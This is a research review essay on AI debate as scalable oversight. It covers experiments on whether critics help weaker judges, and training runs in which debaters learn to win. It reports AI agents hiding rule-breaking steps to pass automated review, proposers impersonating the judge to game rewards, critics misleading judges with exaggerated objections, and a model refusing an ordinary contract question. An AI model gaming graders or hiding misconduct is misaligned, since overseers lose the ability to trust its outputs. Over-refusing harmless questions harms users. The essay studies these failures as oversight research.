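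In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did something similar for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Their agents proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning but argue that the warning applies less to their work, because an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works. That is reasonable, but someone still has to judge whether a benchmark for deception measures deception.

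Even here, the agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore had each agent write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and had other models compare the paper with the code. They found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), not counting any that this monitoring missed. Some of those agents had hidden a rule-breaking step to pass the automated review.

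These experiments weaken the case that companies already need debate, because they show that a lot of useful alignment research can be made gradable. But Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which is itself hard to supervise. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, hopes to get around this partly through theory, because a model can be rewarded for proving a theorem about alignment and the proof can be verified. Someone would still have to judge whether the theorem describes real AI systems.

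### Does supervision change once models pass human level?

Irving expects supervision to go through what he calls a phase shift, rather than get harder gradually in a way that companies can keep up with. The evidence that current models behave reasonably well comes from training in which people could still judge most of the work. Once models are better than their supervisors, training will reward them for whatever the supervisors wrongly approve of, and the earlier evidence may be a poor guide to how they will behave.

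When the interviewer objected that superhuman Go programs had caused no such trouble, Irving replied that they do if they are trained against an opponent of fixed strength. A program trained only to beat a weak player learns moves that work only against weak players, and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, who was once about a 1-dan amateur, had to resist picking up bad habits himself when he played too many games against much weaker opponents.

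In this analogy, the weak opponent is the grader. While the model is worse than the grader, getting better at the task and pleasing the grader are nearly the same thing. Once the model is better than the grader, more training makes it better at pleasing the grader and worse at the task. Self-play avoids this in Go. Debate uses self-play for the critic but not for the judge, who may still be weaker than both debaters. Go also has exact rules for who has won, so a strong opponent will eventually expose bad habits, whereas in research or advice there may be nobody strong enough to expose them.

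The opposing view is that if developers train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scale it up, the good behaviour will carry over. Irving attributes this view to Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and says the two of them were already discussing their disagreement at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. The scaled-up model could then help supervise its successors honestly. If that works, companies may never need the extra expense of debate, even for tasks nobody can check.

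Irving's counterexample is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions and, fairly successfully, not to say racist things. When they added poetry to its training, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write racist poems. The interviewer suggested that a much more capable model would not do this. Irving conceded that generalisation may improve with capability but thought it unwise to rely on that. He mentioned that Claude Fable had recently refused to answer an ordinary question about his rental contract, apparently treating it as a possible cyberattack.

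Neither anecdote is strong evidence. Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and refusing a harmless question is a different failure from behaving badly. Some better evidence for Amodei's side is that the methods Chen and colleagues' agents found on small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But those larger models were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks could measure whether the fixes had worked. The disagreement is about what happens when nothing can measure that. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't confirm that good behaviour has generalised to a task if they can't evaluate the task. So even a company that expects good behaviour to generalise has some use for a better judge, if only to check whether it has.

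### How much of the premise is left

From 2018 to 2024, people could mostly check the tasks that models were trained on. Sparrow was fairly typical in that its developers trained it mainly on factual questions that a person with a search engine could check. Raters did make mistakes, which RLHF could teach models to exploit, as Michael and colleagues warned in 2023. But models were worse than experts at most things, so a company that wanted a better reward signal could usually hire better raters or write better tests.

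The premise is much weaker now, though it still holds in some areas. For mathematics and much of programming, automatic checks still give better rewards than any debate could, and companies can keep finding or creating tasks that can be checked this way. For research judgement and alignment, models already do work that people can't grade reliably. Companies haven't disclosed how much of their training directly rewards that work. Irving thinks they are moving gradually from verifiable tasks to slightly less verifiable ones, using a model's critique as the reward where there is no automatic check. He expects this to work for a while and then break down.

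Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2018 proposal and is now on OpenAI's board, seems to expect something similar. In a November interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he says he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If he is right about the graders, companies can manage without debate for those few generations, which may not be very long at the current pace of releases.

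## Does hearing a debate make a weaker judge more accurate?

When graders miss errors, debate is useful only if it helps them catch more. Most experiments test this with debaters that have not been trained to win, so a positive result may not hold once they are. A negative result is informative only if the judge needed help and the critic could provide it.

### Gains when the judge cannot see the text

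The 2018 proposal included a game in which a small classifier judged images of handwritten digits from only a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two players chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

The first debate experiments with language used reading comprehension. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about long texts they had not read in full, and showed them written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates did not make people more accurate. This was a fair test of debate, since the judges needed help and the people writing the arguments knew the text. The result is evidence against debates of only one or two turns, at least for judges who can't check what they are told.

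A year later, Michael and colleagues let human debaters argue for longer and quote from the text. Judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% after talking to a single consultant. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker language models were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Accuracy also rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, partly by picking the best of several drafts.

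In both of the successful reading experiments, the debaters could see the text and the judge could not. This was a convenient way to make the judge weaker than equally clever debaters, but it could also explain the gains even if lies are not hard to defend.

Suppose that one sentence in the text settles each question. A judge who reads the sentence is always right, and one who doesn't has to guess between two answers. A consultant assigned the right answer quotes the sentence, while a consultant assigned the wrong answer leaves it out. Since each assignment happens half the time, the judge's accuracy is

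0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

In a debate, one debater always defends the right answer and will quote the sentence, so accuracy rises to 100%. This happens because the second debater supplied the evidence, not because the judge followed a difficult argument or caught a lie. Real consultancies are less clear-cut, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues also point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage.

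Someone supervising a superhuman model may have all the evidence they need to judge its work and still not understand that evidence. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an attempt to recreate this situation by having people who couldn't program judge two language models arguing about coding questions.

Hiding text from the judge isn't entirely artificial, though, because nobody has time to read a week of an agent's logs. A critic that finds the one incriminating line would be very useful as a search tool, but a company might get that without training anything to win arguments. The same explanation could apply to a more recent success. *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) reports that debate consistently beat a single expert on six tasks, but the judge in that study couldn't see the evidence either.

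In their 2024 study at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic questions with no hidden text. Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, by a smaller margin, but it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. When the judge and debaters are the same model, the debaters may have no information that the judge lacks, so a null result is only weak evidence against debate. The result with much weaker judges is a bigger problem for debate, because those debaters had plenty of information that the judges lacked. A smaller replication with seven models found that, on questions without hidden text, judges were no longer more accurate when debaters were more persuasive.

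### A critic for a judge who can see everything

Elasky and Nakasako reported another discouraging result in a February 2026 post on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the answers did as well as those who also read the arguments. If neither the debate nor the consultancy arguments made a difference, the judges may have been unable to use them, or the debaters may have had nothing useful to add.

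In May, the same two researchers and Naman Goyal published experiments in which debate helped some judges a great deal. The proposer and the critic were two instances of one model, and the critic was free to agree. A weaker model from the same family could see the whole problem and solution, and judged whether the solution was correct.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can verify the answers to both, so the researchers could check whether the judge's verdicts were correct.

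They measured those verdicts with macro-F1, a score that penalises a judge for approving nearly everything. For each kind of verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "incorrect", TP is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, FP is the number of correct solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of wrong solutions it approves. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

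Macro-F1 can rise much more than accuracy does. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.375. A judge that approves 55 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 40 wrong ones has an accuracy of 75% and a macro-F1 of about 0.715. Its accuracy is 15 percentage points higher than the first judge's, but its macro-F1 is about 34 points higher on a 100-point scale.

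With the main prompt, debate beat consultancy on puzzles by 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and by 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. On code, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for the larger of two pairs of Qwen models, but there was no measurable gain for the smaller Qwen pair or for a pair of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

Michael, commenting on the researchers' post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, worried that scoring judges by F1 favoured debate. A judge that guesses at random and approves half the solutions can get a much better F1 than one that guesses at random and approves 90%. The researchers replied with accuracies. The improvements over consultancy were smaller on this measure, but debate still raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points for each of the puzzle pairs and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on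 code.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much, because plain RLAIF would show the grader the solution without any defence of it. In June, the researchers added olympiad-level mathematics to the post and published scores for both baselines, given here as macro-F1 multiplied by 100:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
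| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
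| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate clearly beats consultancy in five of the eight rows. But on mathematics, hearing the proposer defend its solution made all three judges less accurate than seeing the solution alone, so some of debate's advantage there is that it lowers accuracy less than consultancy does. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher on mathematics with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than when it saw only the solution. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, full debate raised accuracy by 5 to 19 points in four rows. In the other four, it made almost no difference or lowered accuracy.

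Those four gains are still substantial, and mostly of the kind needed for training. In the three successful pairings from May, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions under debate than under consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. This matters because approving a wrong solution reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The critic helped by giving the judge specific evidence, such as an input on which the program fails.

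Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result on code, since adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap. The size of the gain is less certain, because a simpler prompt improved consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code and cut debate's lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

### What the critic knows and what the judge does with it

Debate may help because checking a solution is easier than finding one, but that can't be the whole explanation. Checking was easier in all five of the May pairings, yet debate made no difference in two of them. Across the five, models that could solve 60% to 74% of the problems could correctly assess 76% to 91% of the solutions.

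The gap between the critic's and judge's scores predicted the results better. Elasky and colleagues scored the critic's decisions to agree or disagree in the same way as the judge's verdicts, then compared that score with the judge's score when it saw only the solution. Debate helped when the critic scored clearly higher than the judge. On code, neither critic had much to add, because the gpt-oss critic scored slightly lower than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic scored only 0.7 points higher.

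In the successful pairings, judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the transcripts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did this 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell too, from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges summarised the critic's claims as if they were testimony instead of checking them.

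So the two null results from May don't count against debate where the critic knows more than the judge. The judges made enough mistakes to need help, but the critics couldn't provide it. But the results give a company little reason to add a critic if it already grades with a model as good at spotting errors as the one it is training.

The researchers concluded that debate needs both a better critic and a judge who checks the critic's claims. But they tested only five pairings, and the two unsuccessful ones met neither condition, so the researchers can't separate the effects of these conditions from each other or from the effect of general capability.

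Some evidence also suggests that the successful judges checked less than it appeared. After seeing a critique, their scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, as we'd expect if they simply adopted its verdict. In the June update, the larger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is probably because critics make their mistakes on harder problems. Still, the researchers suspect that the judges were "just rubber stamping" the critics' verdicts, even though the prompts told them to check for themselves.

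If so, debate improved these grades mainly by letting a stronger model do the grading. That works as long as the stronger model aims to be accurate. These critics had no incentive to do otherwise because nobody rewarded them for winning, but a critic trained to win would have an incentive to mislead a judge that trusted it. And if the company could trust the stronger model's verdicts, it would not need the weaker judge.

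Letting the judge check claims may not be enough to solve this. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment in which an honest and a dishonest model debated invented subjects before a smaller model acting as judge. In that experiment, being able to check only some of the claims could make the judge less accurate.

### One critique did as well as a full debate

Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful May pairings, judges gave the same verdict after a single critique as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The table shows the same pattern for the stronger models on mathematics.

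This null result is a good reason to skip extra rounds when grading short, checkable problems with an untrained critic. One failing test case can show that a program is wrong, so there may be nothing left to argue about. If the judge is also copying the critic's verdict, later speeches are unlikely to change the judge's decision. The 2018 proposal included several turns because objections can be flawed too, but these problems rarely tested that reason. Elasky and colleagues also warn that rebuttals might still be useful in training even when they don't change the verdict.

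The critics here could also argue however they liked. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate. Other researchers have proposed stricter rules for breaking an argument into parts.

### People who already have an opinion

In the early reading experiments, judges had no prior views about the texts, and Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on people who did. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about 7 points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

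Carro and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026 on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. They selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

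The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the samples were small. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 did afterward. The final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so we can't be confident that they ended up doing better than they would have by guessing between the two statements. The final scores after debate and consultancy are also too close to tell apart with so few people. The debate group started about 10 points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. The result is an encouraging sign that people can change their minds for the better, but it doesn't show that they became reliable judges.

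When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate participants with others who went on to discuss their answers in groups, 61.3% were right after reading the debate. Just over a quarter of the pool were at least 85% confident, and 75% of them were right. A developer might therefore get better rewards by discarding uncertain verdicts, provided that confidence still predicted accuracy once models had trained against the judges.

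### Model judges that knew too much or too little

The same debates gave mixed results when language models judged them. Here are the accuracies for several judges that the researchers had not prompted to hold a particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
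| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of the judges already knew most of the answers, probably from their training data, so debate had little room to improve their verdicts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the larger judges may also have been too close to the debaters in capability, so the null results for the larger models count only slightly against debate. The apparent drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is more worrying, because a company wouldn't want a critic that talks its grader out of correct answers. But the drop could be noise, and the same judge also got worse after consultancy.

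Gemma-3-4B, by far the smallest judge in the table, made enough mistakes to need help, and its debaters were much more capable. Yet after hearing them, it did no better than chance. This counts against using debate with very weak judges and supports Irving and Askell's idea that a judge needs some minimum capability to benefit.

It also fits Carro and colleagues' tentative suggestion that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. In a 2025 study cited by Elasky and colleagues, Joshua Engels and others found a similar limit in games designed to test oversight. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap in strength, but success in all four declined as the supervised system grew stronger.

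To create judges that needed correcting, Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold false beliefs. After a debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy, across judges given true and false beliefs, rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The prompt told the models both to respond from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, so these failures are weak evidence about judges that are honestly mistaken.

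Using several judges helped people more than models. Combining people's votes, with more weight given to confident ones, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The same method brought no significant improvement for panels of models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, a judge that alone started with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one that alone started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed when the panels contained different models. Adding more copies of the same judge is therefore unlikely to fix errors they share.

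### What happened when the judge was trained

The quantilized debate experiment is an improved version of the 2018 image game. The judge is a small classifier that sees four of an image's 36 patches. In consultancy, one player names what the image shows and picks all four patches. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four. The players search for the moves that work best against the current judge, but they don't learn. In one version, the judge trains on the true answer after each game.

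Once the researchers had trained the judge and let it see the first player's answer, debate offered almost no advantage over consultancy. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 94.4% with consultancy and between 93.3% and 94.1% with two-turn debate. On a harder set of clothing images, it was 75.5% with consultancy and between 75.3% and 76.1% with two-turn debate. Making the debate longer lowered accuracy.

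At first sight, this is one of the strongest null results against debate, because the judge was weak and the players searched for its best responses. The judge had also learned the rules of the game, unlike the language models in most other experiments. The result counts against the idea that adding an opponent always helps a judge who knows what to expect.

But the theory behind debate is mainly about a judge who is short of thinking time, and this judge was short of evidence. Four patches of an image don't contain a long argument that the players can break into simpler steps. Letting the players attach a one-bit symbol to each patch didn't help either, but one bit is too little to convey an explanation. The opponent also used up half of the little evidence the judge could see.

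When the judge could not learn, the results were better for debate. As consultants became better at exploiting the judge, the accuracy of their answers fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of images, while accuracy in debate stayed roughly flat. When both were at full strength, debaters' answers were 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultants'. But they were never more than 2.9 points more accurate than averaging the judge's verdict over random selections of patches. The opponent prevented much of the accuracy loss caused by exploiting the judge but added little information. That could still be valuable to a company that trains a model against a fixed grader, though averaging the judge's verdicts needs no opponent.

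### Checking research for sabotage

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) tested debate on Auditing Sabotage Bench, where the task is to spot flaws planted in research. This task is much closer to those debate was meant for. The paper found little to no benefit from debate over a lone judge.

People often miss these flaws, so an auditor could use help. Debate could provide it only if the debater could recognise sabotage that the judge missed. If both were equally likely to miss it, this is the same kind of failure as the gpt-oss null result, and a stronger debater might do better. If the debater did know more and the judge still didn't improve, the result would count heavily against debate, because checking research is one of the main things its supporters want it for. For now, the result is moderate evidence that having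 models argue isn't enough by itself to make a judge more accurate.

Yudelson and colleagues had more success with groups of agents in which each agent investigated one way the research might have been sabotaged. The groups scored about 0.09 higher than the lone judge in AUROC, the probability that an auditor ranks a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The improvement was within the experiment's noise, so it isn't yet good evidence for the cheaper-rival explanation. But if it holds up in a larger test, dividing the search among many agents may help with this task more than having two of them argue.

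## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Most of the debaters in those experiments were not rewarded for winning. If training them to win mainly teaches them tricks for swaying the judge, debate has failed as a training method, no matter how well models argue without that training.

### The first attempts

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported an early attempt to train debaters in 2023. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Each earned more reward the further the judge leaned towards its side. In Anthropic's earlier debates, the models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Training made the debaters more convincing, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from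 73.1% to 77.7% once Radhakrishnan also trained it on the correct answers. A company wouldn't have correct answers to the questions that debate is meant for, so it would have to hope that the judge's training carried over to them.

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael had more success a year later. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on the same kind of questions before a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote two speeches at each turn. They used the judge's verdicts to estimate which speech was more likely to win, then trained the model to favor it. By the end, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters never trained on correct answers. Consultants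 trained similarly also became more persuasive, but their judge became no more accurate.

To find out where debate's advantage came from, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
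| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points come from hearing a case for both answers. Only the other two could come from the debaters responding to each other or from training against an opponent. The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody can rebut anything, as after two-round debates. So the judge gained very little from refutation, which was supposed to be why debate works.

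Training against an opponent seemed to change what the models learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more of the story than at the start, while the consultant tended to quote less and repeat itself. Debaters that did well with the judge used in training also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98), which was much less true of consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge.

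The experiment is modest evidence against the explanation that debate does not work. But the researchers assigned each debater its answer, so they could not measure whether debate training makes a model better at answering questions, which is mainly what a company would want to know.

### Google DeepMind's experiment on mathematics

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. The proposer started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

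The main comparison was between two-turn debate, in which the judge reads a solution and a critique, and plain RLAIF, in which it reads only the solution. The team also trained a model by RLVR to estimate what a perfect judge could achieve. Otherwise they used the answer key only to measure progress. Each method's accuracy on the test problems, at its best point in training, was:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
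|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Two-turn debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

The share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gap was small, so 45% of it amounts to an advantage for debate of only about 2 percentage points at the peak. The 45% is less certain than the 2 points because there was only one RLVR run. Had that run peaked one percentage point higher, the share would have been 37%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

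### Why the peak matters less than what comes after it

With RLAIF, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and stayed there for many more training steps.

On mathematics, a developer can test every saved version of the model against an answer key and keep the best. A fuzzy task has no answer key, so the developer sees only a rising reward and can't tell when to stop training. The peak of 72.6% therefore overstates how well RLAIF would work on fuzzy tasks, where a company would probably stop too early or too late and release a worse model.

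The accuracy fell because the judge was getting worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge approves, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions it rejects.

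As an invented example, suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and that the judge approves 63 of those and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones. The average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. Now suppose the proposer learns to sound more authoritative without getting better at mathematics, and the judge approves 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the incorrect ones. The reward rises to 0.96 while the MCC falls to 0.20, so someone watching only the reward would think that training was going very well.

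Something like this happened in the RLAIF runs. The proposer learned to insert remarks in which it impersonated the judge, or a critic, even though those runs had no critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer than in the RLAIF runs.

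Another experiment helps explain why such tricks spread so easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the skills the model learned through RLVR carried over much less well to new problems. The drop was smaller when the model learned to convince the judge. A trick that fools a language model may work on any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to certain kinds of problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a few hackable training tasks might affect a model's behaviour widely.

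The team also checked whether both players were learning. They couldn't tell from a stable win rate, because the rate stays the same when both players improve at the same speed. Instead, they paired each saved version of the proposer with slightly earlier and later critics. The critic seemed to improve for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer until about 40%, after which neither got consistently better.

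This is the strongest evidence so far that debate can work. The judge was weaker than the debaters and made mistakes without help, both players learned, and the benefit appeared where debate's supporters had predicted. It doesn't establish that companies need debate, because the comparison was with the simplest form of RLAIF.

Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate fell short of RLVR, but they ran a test that narrows the possible causes. They froze the proposer and trained the critic with the answer key. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. So the critic could learn which solutions were wrong, and the difficulty was convincing the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have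 been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

### Critics learn to hack the judge too

Those results depend on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that the accuracy of the solutions also collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. The paper describes judge hacking as "the default outcome from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

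The limits did not make the critic honest. Its default prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward for objecting. Some of its objections were good, such as pointing out a step that the proposer had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. It also used bold type and capitals, and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

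A smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a worse version of the same problem. Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic, again on mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They tried debates of two and four turns, with the critic always speaking last. In both, the proposer's accuracy rose to a level between those reached with no critic and with RLVR.

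Meanwhile, the judge in the four-turn debates became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then attack the proposer in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The solutions could improve even as the judge deteriorated, because the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem, so the difference between rewards is what matters. Suppose that correct solutions earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.4. A harsh critic might bring these down to 0.3 and 0.1. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more than the incorrect ones, so training still favours them. If the critic gets so persuasive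 that both earn nothing, the rewards no longer differ and the proposer can't learn from them. That may be part of what went wrong in DeepMind's runs without word limits, where the critic won nearly every time.

This also means the two kinds of judge hacking do different amounts of damage. A proposer that hacks the judge gets rewarded for wrong answers, whereas a critic that does so mostly takes reward away from right ones, which slows learning but doesn't directly teach the proposer anything false. Since developers keep only the proposer's answer, they can tolerate a fair amount of bad behaviour from the critic, but not an unlimited amount. A model that learns to bluff as the critic might also bluff in other work, because the same weights are used for both roles. Neither team tested whether this happens.

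### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that debate reduced judge hacking, while Wells and colleagues saw hacking get worse during debate training. The results differ partly because the two groups made different comparisons. Kenton and colleagues found that a judge in a debate did better than a judge that a lone proposer had learned to fool. Wells and colleagues reported a decline within debate, from the start of training to the end.

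The rules also differed. DeepMind limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, while Wells and colleagues allowed each turn up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Giving the critic the last word can't alone explain the difference in results, because DeepMind's two-turn version did so too. But it left the proposer unable to answer a false accusation, and in a longer debate it allowed the critic to change position late.

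Another difference was the difficulty of the problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model had already largely mastered the dataset that Wells and colleagues used, which is probably why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by restricting its reasoning. Harder problems give a critic more reason to learn to find errors. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only when it finds a real error can win just 5% of the time, so nearly all the available reward is for persuading the judge that correct solutions are wrong. If 70% are correct, honest criticism can win 30% of the time.

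The strength of the judge probably also mattered. When Wells and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with the Qwen model itself, the critic learned the same strategy, but the judge deteriorated more slowly and by less. The solutions still improved, but about as much without a critic as with one, probably because that judge was nearly perfect from the start. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that across 12 pairings of a model and a judge, better judges were fooled less in the end (a correlation of −0.69). With so few pairings, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap between judge and model.

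Wells and colleagues' result is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from a single random seed and they had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. But in DeepMind's preliminary runs, too, an unrestricted critic learned to hack the judge. Guan and Hou also saw players settle into degenerate strategies in their small trial of a debate with stricter rules. A developer who tried debate without knowing this would probably have seen it fail and might reasonably have given up. That supports the "not ready" explanation, because the method needed engineering before it worked, and some fairly simple engineering helped a lot.

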